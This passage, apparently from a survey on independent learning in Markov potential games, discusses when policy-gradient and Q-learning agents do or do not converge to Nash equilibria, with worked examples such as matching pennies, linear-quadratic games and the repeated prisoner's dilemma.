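Plank and Zhang obtain a stronger result in continuous time, for agents with independent noise and independent starting states. Each policy has an intercept, which controls the agent's average state, and a slope, which controls how strongly the agent corrects departures from that average. With this representation and symmetric interactions, independent policy gradient converges to an equilibrium, and its cost grows only linearly in the number of agents and logarithmically in $1/\epsilon$. If the interactions are asymmetric, an error remains that is proportional to

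$$C_Q = \max_i \sum_{j \ne i} \big|Q_{ij}^i - Q_{ji}^j\big|,$$

where $Q_{ij}^i$ is agent $i$'s coefficient on the product of its own state and agent $j$'s. If two agents weight their interaction by 1 and 0.8, for example, $C_Q = 0.2$.

### Agents that cannot see their own state

Local policies still require each agent to know its own state exactly. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* drops this requirement for games of fixed length $H$ with decoupled dynamics. Each agent receives noisy observations of its own state, and its policy can depend on its full history of observations and actions.

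These histories do not include rewards. A reward can depend on other agents' states, so an agent that responded to its rewards during an episode would indirectly respond to the other agents. The learning method uses rewards only to update policies between batches of episodes. The three-step proof from the start of this section therefore still works, with an agent's history in place of its state.

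Basing policies on the full history is difficult because there are so many possible histories. With two possible observations and two actions, there are 524,288 possible histories of ten observations and the nine actions between them. The paper therefore restricts policies to a window of the last $m$ observations and the actions between them.

This is reasonable only if old observations lose their importance. The paper therefore assumes filter stability, a condition on an agent's belief, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to its possible hidden states. When the same action and observation are added to two different histories, the distance between the two beliefs must shrink to at most $1-\rho$ times its previous value. With $\rho = 0.5$, ten such steps reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. The assumption holds if states mix quickly and observations are noisy enough, but it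 fails if an agent sees a card once at the start and needs to remember it until the end.

The paper then defines a surrogate game in which the windows are the states. An $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium of this game is also an approximate equilibrium of the original, even against deviations that use the full history. The possible gain from deviating is at most

$$\epsilon + 8H^2(1-\rho)^{m-1}.$$

With $H = 100$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $m = 17$, the second term is about 1.2, which is small in a game where values can reach 100. But even with only two observations and two actions, there are 8.6 billion possible windows of this length.

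The surrogate game has an exact potential, although the paper proves only that it nearly has one, with an error of at most $8H^2(1-\rho)^{m-1}$ for any unilateral deviation. The earlier lemma applies directly because each agent's window evolves separately and averaging $\psi_i$ over the agents' beliefs leaves a function of the other agents' windows and actions. Truncation still causes errors, because the surrogate's equilibria differ from those of the original game and the agents learn from real play, which does not follow the surrogate's transitions.

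Longer windows reduce these errors but need much more data. In the paper's bound, each extra observation in the window multiplies the number of episodes per update by

$$\frac{A^2}{\beta^2\epsilon^2},$$

where $A$ is the largest number of actions and $\beta$ is a lower bound on the probability of every observation in every state. With $A = 2$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this factor is 6,400. The required window grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, so the total cost grows roughly like $1/\epsilon$ raised to a multiple of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. This is the quasi-polynomial cost mentioned in the fourth section.

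Earlier methods that rely on shared information need resources that grow exponentially with the number of agents, but this method does not. However, the theorem assumes that during learning the agents' policies reach the windows that a best response would reach, and do so often enough. Nobody can check this before running the algorithm, and the paper lists it as a limitation. In simulations of a shared radio channel and a cooperative grid world, the method converged, and longer windows brought it closer to an equilibrium of the original game.

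### Networks and the decay of influence

Many systems fall between full coupling and complete separation. In a road or power network, an agent may affect its neighbours directly and distant agents only through a chain of others. *Convergence Rates for Localized Actor-Critic in Networked Markov Potential Games* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) models such systems as a graph. An agent's next state depends on its own action, its own state and its neighbours' states, and its reward depends only on agents within $h_r$ links. Each agent chooses its action using only its own state.

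Because influence travels one link per step, an event $h$ links away takes about $h$ steps to affect an agent, and discounting then multiplies its effect by about $\gamma^h$. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (2019) calls this the exponential decay property and uses it to estimate action values from a neighbourhood instead of the whole network. For rewards between 0 and 1, Zhou and colleagues bound the error from ignoring everyone more than $h$ links away by

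$$\frac{2\gamma^{h-h_r+1}}{1-\gamma} \qquad (h \ge h_r).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $h_r = 1$, a radius of 10 gives an error bound of 7, and the values cannot exceed 10. A radius of 50 lowers the bound to 0.1, but a neighbourhood of that radius contains 5,101 agents on a square grid. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bound of 0.1 requires a radius of about 760.

*Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* proves that influence fades faster than this bound suggests in systems where the starting state soon has little effect. With average rewards, there is no discounting to weaken distant influence, so *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) instead assumes a limit on how strongly agents affect each other. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) uses the same approach.

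A game in which agents' influence decays with distance need not have a potential. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) proves that the decay property holds, with rate $\gamma$, even when each agent's policy depends on its neighbours' states. But this property only limits the effect of distant agents, and a single nearby agent can prevent a potential from existing. The two agents in the copying example could be neighbours, and their game has no potential.

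Zhou and colleagues therefore assume a potential structure separately. In a networked Markov potential game, each agent $i$ has a local potential $\Phi_i$. When any one agent within $k$ links of $i$ changes its policy and the others keep theirs, $\Phi_i$ changes by the same amount as that agent's value. This condition becomes stricter as $k$ grows. When $k = 0$, every game satisfies it, because $\Phi_i$ can be agent $i$'s own value. When $k$ is large enough to include every agent, the game must have an ordinary potential.

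Their illustration is a traffic game in which agents travel to their destinations and are penalized for congestion on each road. This game does not need local potentials. Each agent's movement depends only on its own position and action, so with local policies the discounted negative of Rosenthal's sum, plus the agents' individual time penalties, is an ordinary potential.

The learning method is localized actor-critic. Its critic estimates an agent's action values from the states of agents within $h$ links, using a weighted sum of features. Its actor uses these estimates to update a policy that reads only the agent's own state. Agents therefore use information about their neighbours while learning but not while acting, so they cannot react to them as the copying example requires.

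With exact gradients, Zhou and colleagues bound the average Nash regret after $M$ updates by a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$ plus a term proportional to $\sqrt{\nu(k)}$. The quantity $\nu(k)$ measures how much agents more than $k$ links away can affect a local potential $\Phi_i$ by changing their policies. More updates do not remove the second term, because distant agents update at the same time and can lower $\Phi_i$. Because of the square root, this term shrinks slowly as $k$ grows; if $\nu(k)$ falls as $0.9^k$, reducing the term tenfold requires increasing $k$ by about 44.

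Agents that learn from samples need on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ samples to get within $\epsilon$ of the remaining error. That error also includes contributions from the critic's truncation, its limited features and random exploration.

Each agent's computation stays local, but the guarantee from Zhou and colleagues still worsens exponentially as agents are added. They present it as the first such bound for competitive agents that does not depend on the number of agents, and that number does not appear directly in the main terms, which contain the size of the largest neighbourhood instead. But the bound is also proportional to $D$, here defined as one divided by the smallest share of time that any joint policy spends in any *joint* state. Twenty agents with two states each have 1,048,576 joint states, so $D$ is at least that large.

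*Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* (2026) gives a different reason to expect local methods to work. In its model, if the players' individual characteristics are independent, the correlation between two players' equilibrium actions falls exponentially with the distance between them in the graph. This result applies to equilibrium behaviour, whereas the learning bounds require influence to decrease with distance under every joint policy the agents might try while learning.

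## Policy gradient without a potential

Agents can run independent policy gradient in a game that has no potential, and sometimes it works, as in the copying example of the previous section. In other games, the agents circle an equilibrium without reaching it, or move away from it even if they start very close.

### Circling in matching pennies

In matching pennies, let $u$ and $v$ be the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of heads exceed 1/2. The first player's expected payoff is $4uv$ and the second's is $-4uv$, the form that *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (2011) also uses. If both players continuously adjust their own probabilities at a rate equal to their own gradients, then

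$$\frac{du}{dt} = 4v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -4u.$$

The first player increases its probability of heads when the second plays heads more than half the time, and the second decreases its probability of heads when the first plays heads more than half the time. The squared distance from the equilibrium, $u^2 + v^2$, stays constant because its rate of change is $2u(4v) + 2v(-4u) = 0$. The players therefore circle the equilibrium and return to their starting point every $\pi/2$ units of time.

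Actual learning takes finite steps. After a simultaneous update with step size $\eta$, the new values are $u + 4\eta v$ and $v - 4\eta u$, and the squared distance is

$$(1 + 16\eta^2)(u^2+v^2).$$

Each step follows the tangent to the circle, so it ends slightly further out. With $\eta = 0.05$, the distance from the center grows by 2% per update. If the first player starts at 0.6 and the second at 0.5, their strategies complete almost three turns and hit the edge of the square of valid probabilities on the 86th update. After that, the projection keeps the strategies inside the square, and they continue to circle near its edge.

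Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it. With steps a tenth as large, the distance takes about 100 times as many updates to grow by the same factor. If the step size shrinks as $0.05/t$, the distance still grows, but by only 3% over the whole run.

In a potential game, the first-order gain from a small step outweighs the second-order error from moving simultaneously. In matching pennies, the first-order change in distance to the equilibrium is zero, so only the error remains. The stationary points are still Nash equilibria, so if the agents converge, they converge to an equilibrium. But the convergence proof for potential games relied on a bounded function that rises with every update, and matching pennies has no such function.

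Markov games can behave the same way. In the exclusive-or game from the fifth section, two agents with opposed interests determine the next state by matching or not matching. Their values depend on their policies only through the probability of a match in each state, which is $1/2 + 2u_sv_s$ in state $s$. If $F_s$ is the derivative of agent A's value with respect to this probability, A's gradient is $2F_sv_s$ and B's is $-2F_su_s$. Their contributions to the change in the squared distance $u_s^2 + v_s^2$ cancel as before, so the agents' probabilities stay on a separate circle in each state.

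The delayed effects make the rotation faster. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and both states equally likely at the start, $F_0$ is 9 near the equilibrium, so the agents turn 4.5 times as fast as in matching pennies. If A starts at 0.6 in state 0 and all other probabilities start at 1/2, the agents reach the edge on the sixth update with the step size of 0.05.

### Which small games rotate

*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) works out the continuous dynamics of every one-shot game with two agents and two actions each. Let $c_1$ be the change in agent 1's gradient per unit of agent 2's probability, and let $c_2$ be the change in agent 2's gradient per unit of agent 1's probability. In matching pennies these are 4 and −4, and in the stag hunt both are 3.

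If $c_1$ and $c_2$ have opposite signs, the agents follow ellipses around the mixed equilibrium if it lies inside the square, and otherwise converge to a point on the edge. If the signs are the same, the agents move away from the centre and end at a corner. If either $c_1$ or $c_2$ is zero, they also converge.

When $c_1$ and $c_2$ have the same sign, dividing each agent's payoff by $|c_i|$ makes them equal, which gives the game a weighted potential. So among these small games, lasting rotation occurs only in those without a weighted potential. The converse fails, because a game with $c_1 = 0$ and $c_2 = 1$ has no weighted potential, but policy gradient still converges.

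Singh and colleagues also prove that the average payoffs over time always approach those of some Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, $4uv$ averages to zero, the equilibrium payoff, around a circle. But this does not make the agents' current policies an equilibrium. On a circle of radius 0.3, the two players' possible gains from deviating add up to at least 0.6 at every point, so at least one player could always gain 0.3 or more.

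### Changing the updates

The natural gradient does not solve the problem. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) cites earlier work showing that a broad family of methods, including gradient ascent and multiplicative weights, moves away from the equilibrium in zero-sum games. Different or shrinking step sizes do not prevent this.

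Bailey and colleagues instead let the players take turns, so that the second player responds to the first player's new probability. In matching pennies, this keeps the quantity

$$u^2 + v^2 + 4\eta uv$$

exactly constant as long as the players stay inside the square. With the same start and step size as before, the distance from the equilibrium stays between about 0.095 and 0.105 instead of growing. The players still cycle, however.

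To converge, the players need a step that points inside the circle. In the extragradient method, both players take a trial step, measure their gradients there, and apply those gradients from the original point. This multiplies the squared distance from the center by $1 - 16\eta^2 + 256\eta^4$. With $\eta = 0.05$, the distance shrinks by about 2% per update.

*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) cites proofs by Daskalakis and colleagues that independent policy gradient converges in zero-sum Markov games. These proofs require one player to learn much more slowly than the other, so they do not contradict the circling described above.

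### Linear-quadratic games that repel gradient learning

In matching pennies, the continuous dynamics keep a constant distance from the equilibrium. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, find games where policy gradient moves away from the equilibrium even with arbitrarily small steps.

In these games, the state is a vector $z$ that changes according to $z_{t+1} = Az_t + \sum_i B_iu_{i,t}$. Agent $i$ sees the whole state, takes the action $u_i = -K_iz$, and adjusts the matrix $K_i$ to reduce its total cost, which is the sum of $z^{\top}Q_iz + u_i^{\top}R_iu_i$ over an infinite horizon. The starting state is random, but the transitions are deterministic. As in finite games, every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium.

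Whether gradient descent can reach an equilibrium depends on the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the agents' gradients change when their policies change. If an eigenvalue has a negative real part, small departures from the equilibrium grow in the corresponding direction. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that if some eigenvalues have negative real parts and the others positive ones, the set of nearby starting points from which the agents converge to the equilibrium has zero volume, so agents that start at random almost surely miss it.

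Simultaneous gradient steps can move two agents away from such an equilibrium even though neither can lower its own cost by changing its choice alone. Suppose agent 1 chooses a number $x$ with cost $x^2/2 + 2xy$, and agent 2 chooses $y$ with cost $y^2/2 + 2xy$. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. At $x = 0.1$ and $y = -0.1$, agent 1's gradient is $x + 2y = -0.1$, so it raises $x$, while agent 2's is $y + 2x = 0.1$, so it lowers $y$. Both move further from zero. The Jacobian of the two gradients has eigenvalues 3 and −1. This game has a potential, but the potential has no minimum, like the example from Hosseinirad and colleagues in the previous section.

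The Jacobian is hard to write down for linear-quadratic games, so Mazumdar and colleagues sampled games at random. They used two agents and a two-dimensional state, so each agent had two numbers to learn. They varied agent 2's effect $b$ on the first part of the state, its penalty $q$ on the second part, and its penalty $r$ on its own action. For each setting of these parameters, they drew 1,000 matrices $A$ with entries between 0 and 1, found an equilibrium of each game, and numerically computed the Jacobian's eigenvalues there.

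Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that gradient descent almost surely avoids. With $b = 0$, the share was at least 5% for every tested value of $q$ and $r$, and reached 25% at $q = 0.01$ and $r$ near 0.35. But no such games appeared when $b$ varied between −0.5 and 0.5 with $q = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$. These results are hard to reconcile, because both series cover settings at or very near $b = 0$, $q = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$. The percentages also depend on an arbitrary way of drawing games, so they show that the problem is easy to find but not how common it is in applications.

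In two of these games, the agents started within 0.25 of the equilibrium and used a step size of 0.05. They moved away and settled into a cycle, which was the same from different starting points. In the first game, the most negative eigenvalue was −0.21, so a small departure in the corresponding direction doubles about every 66 updates. Unlike in the small games that Singh and colleagues studied, neither the average policies nor the average payoffs approached their equilibrium values. A three-agent version also cycled.

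Zero-sum linear-quadratic games cannot have this kind of equilibrium, because the agents' effects on each other's gradients are equal and opposite. These effects can cause rotation but not growth. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) proves global convergence for methods with nested updates, where one agent optimises its policy between the other's steps.

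### A convergence proof for noisy systems

Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium*, reply with a positive result. Their game lasts a fixed number of steps $T$, each agent has a separate matrix $K_{i,t}$ for each step, and random noise disturbs the state at every step. They also assume a unique equilibrium, which Mazumdar and colleagues could not guarantee for their games.

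The agents use the natural policy gradient, which here multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the state's covariance matrix. If the game meets a further condition, the agents approach the equilibrium from their starting policies at a linear rate, so the number of updates needed to reduce the error to $\epsilon$ grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The error is the sum, over all agents, of how much an agent's cost would exceed its equilibrium cost if it played its current policy and the others played their equilibrium policies.

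Hambly and colleagues describe the condition as a requirement for enough noise:

$$\frac{\sigma^5}{\|\Sigma^*\|} > 20\,(N-1)^2\,T^2 d\;\frac{b^4\,(C+\psi)^4}{\sigma_Q^2\,\sigma_R^2}\Big(\frac{\bar\rho^{2T}-1}{\bar\rho^2-1}\Big)^2.$$

On the left, $\sigma$ measures how much the starting state and the noise vary in the direction where they vary least, and $\Sigma^*$ sums the state's covariance matrices at equilibrium. On the right, $N$ is the number of agents, $d$ is the dimension of the state, and $b$ measures how strongly the agents affect it. $C$ is the largest equilibrium cost and $\psi$ is the largest excess cost at the start, so the condition also restricts the starting policies. $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_R$ are the smallest penalties on states and actions, and $\bar\rho > 1$ bounds how fast the state can grow.

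They suggest that noise smooths the costs and helps the agents escape the traps in the earlier examples. This cannot explain the result for exact natural gradients. Their update is

$$K_{i,t} \leftarrow K_{i,t} - 2\eta\Big(R_{i,t}K_{i,t} - B_{i,t}^{\top}P_{i,t+1}\big(A_t - \textstyle\sum_j B_{j,t}K_{j,t}\big)\Big),$$

where $P_{i,t+1}$ depends only on the penalties, the dynamics and the current policies. The noise covariance has cancelled out, so the agents follow the same path at every noise level. Nor does making everything noisier help to satisfy the condition. If the covariances of the starting state and the noise both become ten times larger, the costs do too, and both sides of the inequality grow by a factor of 10,000.

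The condition mainly limits how strongly the agents affect the shared state. It holds automatically in large populations where each agent's effect shrinks as $1/N$. But it is so strict that the paper's own two-player example does not seem to meet it. With that example's parameters, the left-hand side is below 0.00001 and the right-hand side is above 0.001. To meet the condition, the agents' effects on the state would have to be more than four times weaker.

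The state's covariance does not cancel in the ordinary policy gradient, so noise in the system can change the path of learning. Hambly and colleagues prove that this method also converges, under stricter conditions. Gradient estimates can be noisy too, and Mazumdar and colleagues note that policy gradient with unbiased estimates and shrinking steps still avoids the equilibria in their examples.

In experiments, the natural gradient converged in a finite-horizon version of Mazumdar and colleagues' games with suitable starting policies and step sizes, and in another example it converged with less noise than the theorem requires. But the comparison changes the algorithm, horizon, policies and noise at once, so it does not show which change matters. *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2024) warns that the natural gradient may still fail without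 noise unless one chooses the starting policies and step sizes carefully.

### Strict equilibria attract nearby policies

*Gradient play in stochastic games* proves a local result for finite Markov games without assuming a potential. At a strict equilibrium, every agent would lose by changing its action in any state, so its gradient points toward the equilibrium action. Because gradients change continuously with the policies, this still holds when the other agents deviate slightly from equilibrium.

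To say how close the agents must start, let $g_i(s)$ be the advantage of agent $i$'s equilibrium action in state $s$ over its next-best action, and let

$$\Delta = \min_{i,s}\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{1-\gamma}\,g_i(s).$$

Measure the distance from the equilibrium by adding up the differences in an agent's action probabilities in one state, and taking the largest such sum over agents and states. For rewards between 0 and 1, convergence is certain if this distance is at most

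$$\frac{\Delta\,(1-\gamma)^3}{8\,n\,S\sum_i|A_i|},$$

where $S$ is the number of states. Each update then reduces the distance by at least $\eta\Delta/2$ until it reaches zero. The agents arrive exactly at the equilibrium in a finite number of updates, or even in one if the step is large enough.

Agents that estimate their gradients from play can converge too. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, study equilibria $\pi^*$ that are stable in the sense that

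$$\sum_i (\pi_i-\pi_i^*)^{\top}\nabla_{\pi_i}J_i(\pi) < 0$$

for every other joint policy $\pi$ nearby. This means that a small step along the agents' gradients brings them closer to $\pi^*$. In matching pennies the sum is $4uv - 4uv = 0$, so the mixed equilibrium just fails the test.

If the agents start close enough to a stable equilibrium and use suitably small, shrinking steps, they converge to it with any chosen probability below 1. Certainty is impossible because a run of bad estimates can carry them out of the region. Under a stronger, second-order version of the condition, Giannou and colleagues also bound the speed after $k$ episodes:

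| Gradient information | Squared distance from the equilibrium | Episodes needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Falls geometrically with a constant step size | A fixed number |
| Unbiased estimates with bounded variance | Proportional to $1/k$ | 4 times as many |
| Estimates from the agent's own rewards | Proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$ | 16 times as many |

These rates apply to the agents' current policies, whereas Leonardos and colleagues' guarantee for sampled play covers only the best joint policy reached during training.

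Giannou and colleagues leave open whether a non-strict equilibrium can satisfy these conditions, but in the finite games they study, none can. If an equilibrium is not strict, some agent has two equally good actions in some state and can move probability between them. By the performance difference lemma from the third section, this does not change the agent's value. The sum above is therefore zero along that line of policies, so the equilibrium is not stable. The results thus cover only strict equilibria and do not apply to the exclusive-or game or any other game that has only mixed equilibria.

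For strict equilibria, a small change to the algorithm gives exact convergence after finitely many episodes despite the noise. Each agent keeps a running total of its gradient steps and projects that total to get its policy, leaving the total itself unchanged. Suppose an agent's totals for two actions are 3 and 0, which project to probabilities of 1 and 0. A bad estimate that adds 0.5 to the second total does not change the policy. Under ordinary projected gradient, the agent would have stored 1 and 0, and the same estimate would change its probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25.

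### Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The repeated prisoner's dilemma from the fifth section has no potential, but it has at least two strict equilibria if the agents are patient and the record of past cooperation is accurate enough. In one, both agents always defect. In the other, they cooperate in state 1, which indicates that both cooperated at the previous step, and defect in state 2.

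*Gradient play in stochastic games* tests how often gradient learning reaches the cooperative equilibrium when $\gamma = 0.95$. The starting policies favoured this equilibrium. Each agent cooperated in state 1 with a probability drawn uniformly between 0.6 and 1, and always defected in state 2, as in the equilibrium. Across ten batches of 100 runs at each noise level, an average of 47.8% of runs reached cooperation when the record was wrong 10% of the time, 66.3% when it was wrong 5% of the time, and 77.4% at 1%.

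A short calculation explains these numbers. Suppose both agents cooperate in state 1 with probability $q$, and write $h = \gamma(1-2\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the noise level. Cooperating costs an agent 1 immediately, but raises the probability that state 1 comes next by $(1-2\epsilon)q$. Being in state 1 instead of state 2 is worth $q/(1-hq^2)$. Cooperation therefore pays if

$$\frac{hq^2}{1-hq^2} > 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{1}{\sqrt{2h}}.$$

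Above this threshold, both agents' gradients increase cooperation, and below it they reduce it. If the agents start with different probabilities, a reasonable approximation is to compare their average with the threshold. The share of starting points above it closely matches the simulation:

| Noise | Threshold for cooperation in state 1 | Share of starting points above it | Runs that reached cooperation |
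|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 45% | 47.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 66% | 66.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 78% | 77.4% |

The result thus depended largely on the starting policies. If both agents started by cooperating half the time in state 1, with the same policy in state 2, they would learn to defect at all three noise levels.

The simulation also shows that the theorem's radius is very conservative. If play is equally likely to start in either state and rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the radius is about 0.000003. In the simulation, agents started up to 0.8 away and often converged. The radius also doesn't explain the effect of noise. It is the same at all three noise levels because the smallest advantage here is the advantage of defecting in state 2, which is always 1 before rescaling.

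The paper attributes the trend to the larger advantage of cooperating in state 1, which fits the calculation above. But the weighted advantages it reports, from 433.3 to 2,498.6, are at least ten times what its formula gives.

### Other structure, or a weaker goal

Recent work on general rewards mostly replaces the potential with another assumption or aims for something weaker than a Nash equilibrium. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* studies long-run average rewards and assumes that each agent's state evolves separately, with no potential condition on the rewards.

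*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) makes no structural assumption about the game. The agents learn independently, using a layered form of optimistic mirror descent with step sizes that increase over time. This method is related to the policy mirror descent in the fourth section. It converges with sub-exponential complexity, but to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the agents' choices may be correlated.

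## Equilibria that remain without a potential

Every finite Markov game has a Nash equilibrium, and a game without an exact potential may still have a deterministic one. The harder questions are whether an algorithm can find an equilibrium in reasonable time and whether agents that learn separately will reach one. The table gives the answers for four cases. Weakly acyclic games, defined below, are those in which best responses can always lead to a deterministic equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker than a Nash equilibrium and lets agents coordinate through a shared random signal.

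| Equilibrium | Does it exist? | Can an algorithm compute it efficiently? | Do independent learners reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic Nash, weakly acyclic games | Yes | Best responses find it, but may need very many switches | With high probability, using a form of Q-learning |
| Stationary Nash, all games | Yes | No, under a standard assumption | Not in general |
| Stationary coarse correlated, all games | Yes | No, under the same assumption | Not in polynomial time |
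| Non-stationary coarse correlated, all games | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they share random numbers after training |

### Weighted and ordinal potentials

The mildest way to weaken the definition is to let each agent measure its gains in its own units. This gives the weighted potential from the third section, which changes by a positive constant $w_i$ times agent $i$'s change in value when agent $i$ deviates. If we multiply agent 1's rewards in a Markov potential game by 10, the new game usually has no exact potential, but the original potential is a weighted potential for it, with $w_1 = 1/10$ and all other weights equal to 1.

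An ordinal potential $\Phi_s$ rises under a unilateral deviation exactly when the deviating agent's value rises, but the two changes may differ in size. The proof in the second section that a deterministic equilibrium exists uses only the direction of each change, so it also works for any continuous ordinal potential. The exclusive-or game has no deterministic equilibrium and therefore no continuous ordinal potential.

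Leonardos and colleagues state that their battle of the sexes, which has no exact potential, has the one-shot potential $\phi$ as an ordinal one. This is correct. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that A and B play 0, then

$$\phi = 12\big(p-\tfrac23\big)\big(q-\tfrac16\big) + \tfrac23,$$

and differentiating the long-run values gives

$$\frac{\partial V_A}{\partial p} = \frac{(6q-1)(2-\gamma q)}{(1-\gamma pq)^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial V_B}{\partial q} = \frac{2(3p-2)(2-\gamma p)}{(1-\gamma pq)^2}.$$

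A gains by raising $p$ exactly when $q > 1/6$, and B gains by raising $q$ exactly when $p > 2/3$. The function $\phi$ rises under the same conditions.

However, the game has no weighted potential, because that would require the ratio between the two agents' mixed second derivatives to be constant. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the ratio is about 0.8 at $p = q = 0$ and 2.3 at $p = q = 1$.

The one-shot potential works here because of a coincidence in the payoffs. At $q = 1/6$, both of A's actions give it a payoff of exactly 0 in the current round, which is also what it receives after play leaves this state, so A is indifferent to how long play continues. If A received an extra 1 in every round, its threshold would fall from 0.167 to about 0.154, and between these two values any change in A's policy that raised its return would lower $\phi$. The product $(p - 2/3)(q - 0.154)$ would then be an ordinal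 potential, so finding one can require working out the long-run incentives first.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma doesn't even have an ordinal potential. In the loop from the fifth section, the deviating agents' gains were 8, 0, 10 and 9. An ordinal potential would have to rise at three of these steps and stay level at the other, so it couldn't return to its starting value at the end of the loop.

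### Does policy gradient converge with an ordinal potential?

Leonardos and colleagues claim that independent policy gradient eventually converges in ordinal games. The third section objected that the agents may not be performing gradient ascent on $\Phi$. The argument also relies on a lemma, proved for exact potentials, that every critical point of $\Phi$ is a Nash equilibrium. This may not hold for an ordinal potential. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the agents defect with probabilities $x$ and $y$, the exact potential is $x + y$. The function $(x+y-1)^3$ increases with $x + y$, so it is an ordinal potential. Its gradient is zero at $x = y = 1/2$, although each agent would gain there by defecting more.

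Part of the argument can be repaired. If a small change in agent $i$'s policy has a positive slope in $V_i$, it raises $V_i$ and therefore $\Phi$, so the slope of $\Phi$ in that direction can't be negative. This is true in every direction. Ignoring the components that would change the sum of an agent's probabilities, we therefore have

$$\nabla_{\pi_i}\Phi(\pi) = \lambda_i(\pi)\,\nabla_{\pi_i}V_i(\pi), \qquad \lambda_i(\pi) \ge 0,$$

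wherever the agent's own gradient isn't zero and its policy gives every action positive probability. The factor $\lambda_i$ plays the part of a weight, but it changes with the joint policy. If agents adjust continuously, $\Phi$ never falls.

Finite steps need more. Suppose that $\Phi$ is $\beta$-smooth and every $\lambda_i$ is at least some $\lambda > 0$ throughout the policy space. Then an update in which agent $i$'s policy changes by $\Delta_i$ raises $\Phi$ by at least

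$$\Big(\frac{\lambda}{\eta} - \frac{\beta}{2}\Big)\sum_i\|\Delta_i\|^2.$$

This is positive for step sizes below $2\lambda/\beta$, and the rest of the original proof then holds. In the battle of the sexes with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\lambda$ is about 0.018 and $\beta$ is 12, so agents that update $p$ and $q$ directly converge with step sizes below 0.003.

Leonardos and colleagues assume only that $\Phi$ is differentiable, which guarantees neither condition. If $\lambda_i$ can approach zero, the error from moving simultaneously may outweigh the progress. The claim may still be true for small enough steps, but their remark doesn't prove it. Weighted potentials don't have this problem because their weights are constant.

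### Weakly acyclic games

Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, use a still weaker condition, weak acyclicity, and consider only deterministic policies. In a strict best-reply path, one agent at a time replaces a policy that isn't a best response with one that is. A Markov game is weakly acyclic if, from every deterministic joint policy, some such path ends at an equilibrium.

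*Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) points out that agents who take turns playing best replies reach a pure equilibrium whenever those replies never form a cycle. Every finite Markov game with an exact or ordinal potential meets this condition, for the same reason that taking turns leads to a pure equilibrium in a one-shot potential game.

Weak acyclicity also allows cycles, as long as the players can get from them to an equilibrium through improving switches. Suppose the second player in matching pennies can also pass, in which case both players get 1 if the first player shows heads and 0 if the first player shows tails. Every switch in the original cycle is still a best reply. But when the first player shows heads, passing is as good for the second player as showing tails, and the combination of heads and passing is an equilibrium. If the second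 player chooses between these two replies with equal probability, the chance of choosing tails ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is weakly acyclic when $\gamma = 0.9$ and the record of past cooperation is accurate. Each agent has four deterministic policies, with the following best replies:

| Other agent's policy | Best reply |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always defect |
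| Always defect | Always defect |
| Cooperate only after mutual cooperation | Cooperate only after mutual cooperation |
| Cooperate only when the last step was not mutual cooperation | Always defect |

From any of the 16 joint policies, it takes at most two switches to reach an equilibrium, either mutual defection or conditional cooperation. This doesn't contradict the loop that ruled out a potential, because the improvements in that loop aren't all best replies. In its last step, agent 2 gained 9 by returning to conditional cooperation, but it could have gained 10 by always defecting.

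*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) points out that a game may not be weakly acyclic even if all players agree on the best outcome. Suppose matching pennies had a third action that pays each player 10 if both choose it and −5 if only one does. Both players prefer the outcome where both choose it, but neither gains by switching to it alone, so best replies cycle among the four original outcomes.

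According to *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023), most games are not weakly acyclic, and deciding whether a given game is weakly acyclic remains an open problem. We can check a small finite game by listing the best replies, as above, so the difficulty lies in larger games. Two agents with two actions in each of ten states already have 1,048,576 deterministic joint policies.

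### Decentralised Q-learning

Arslan and Yüksel's learning method lets agents follow best-reply paths without observing each other's actions. It divides time into long phases:

1. At the start of a phase, each agent has a deterministic policy. It keeps this policy for the whole phase but occasionally tries a random action.
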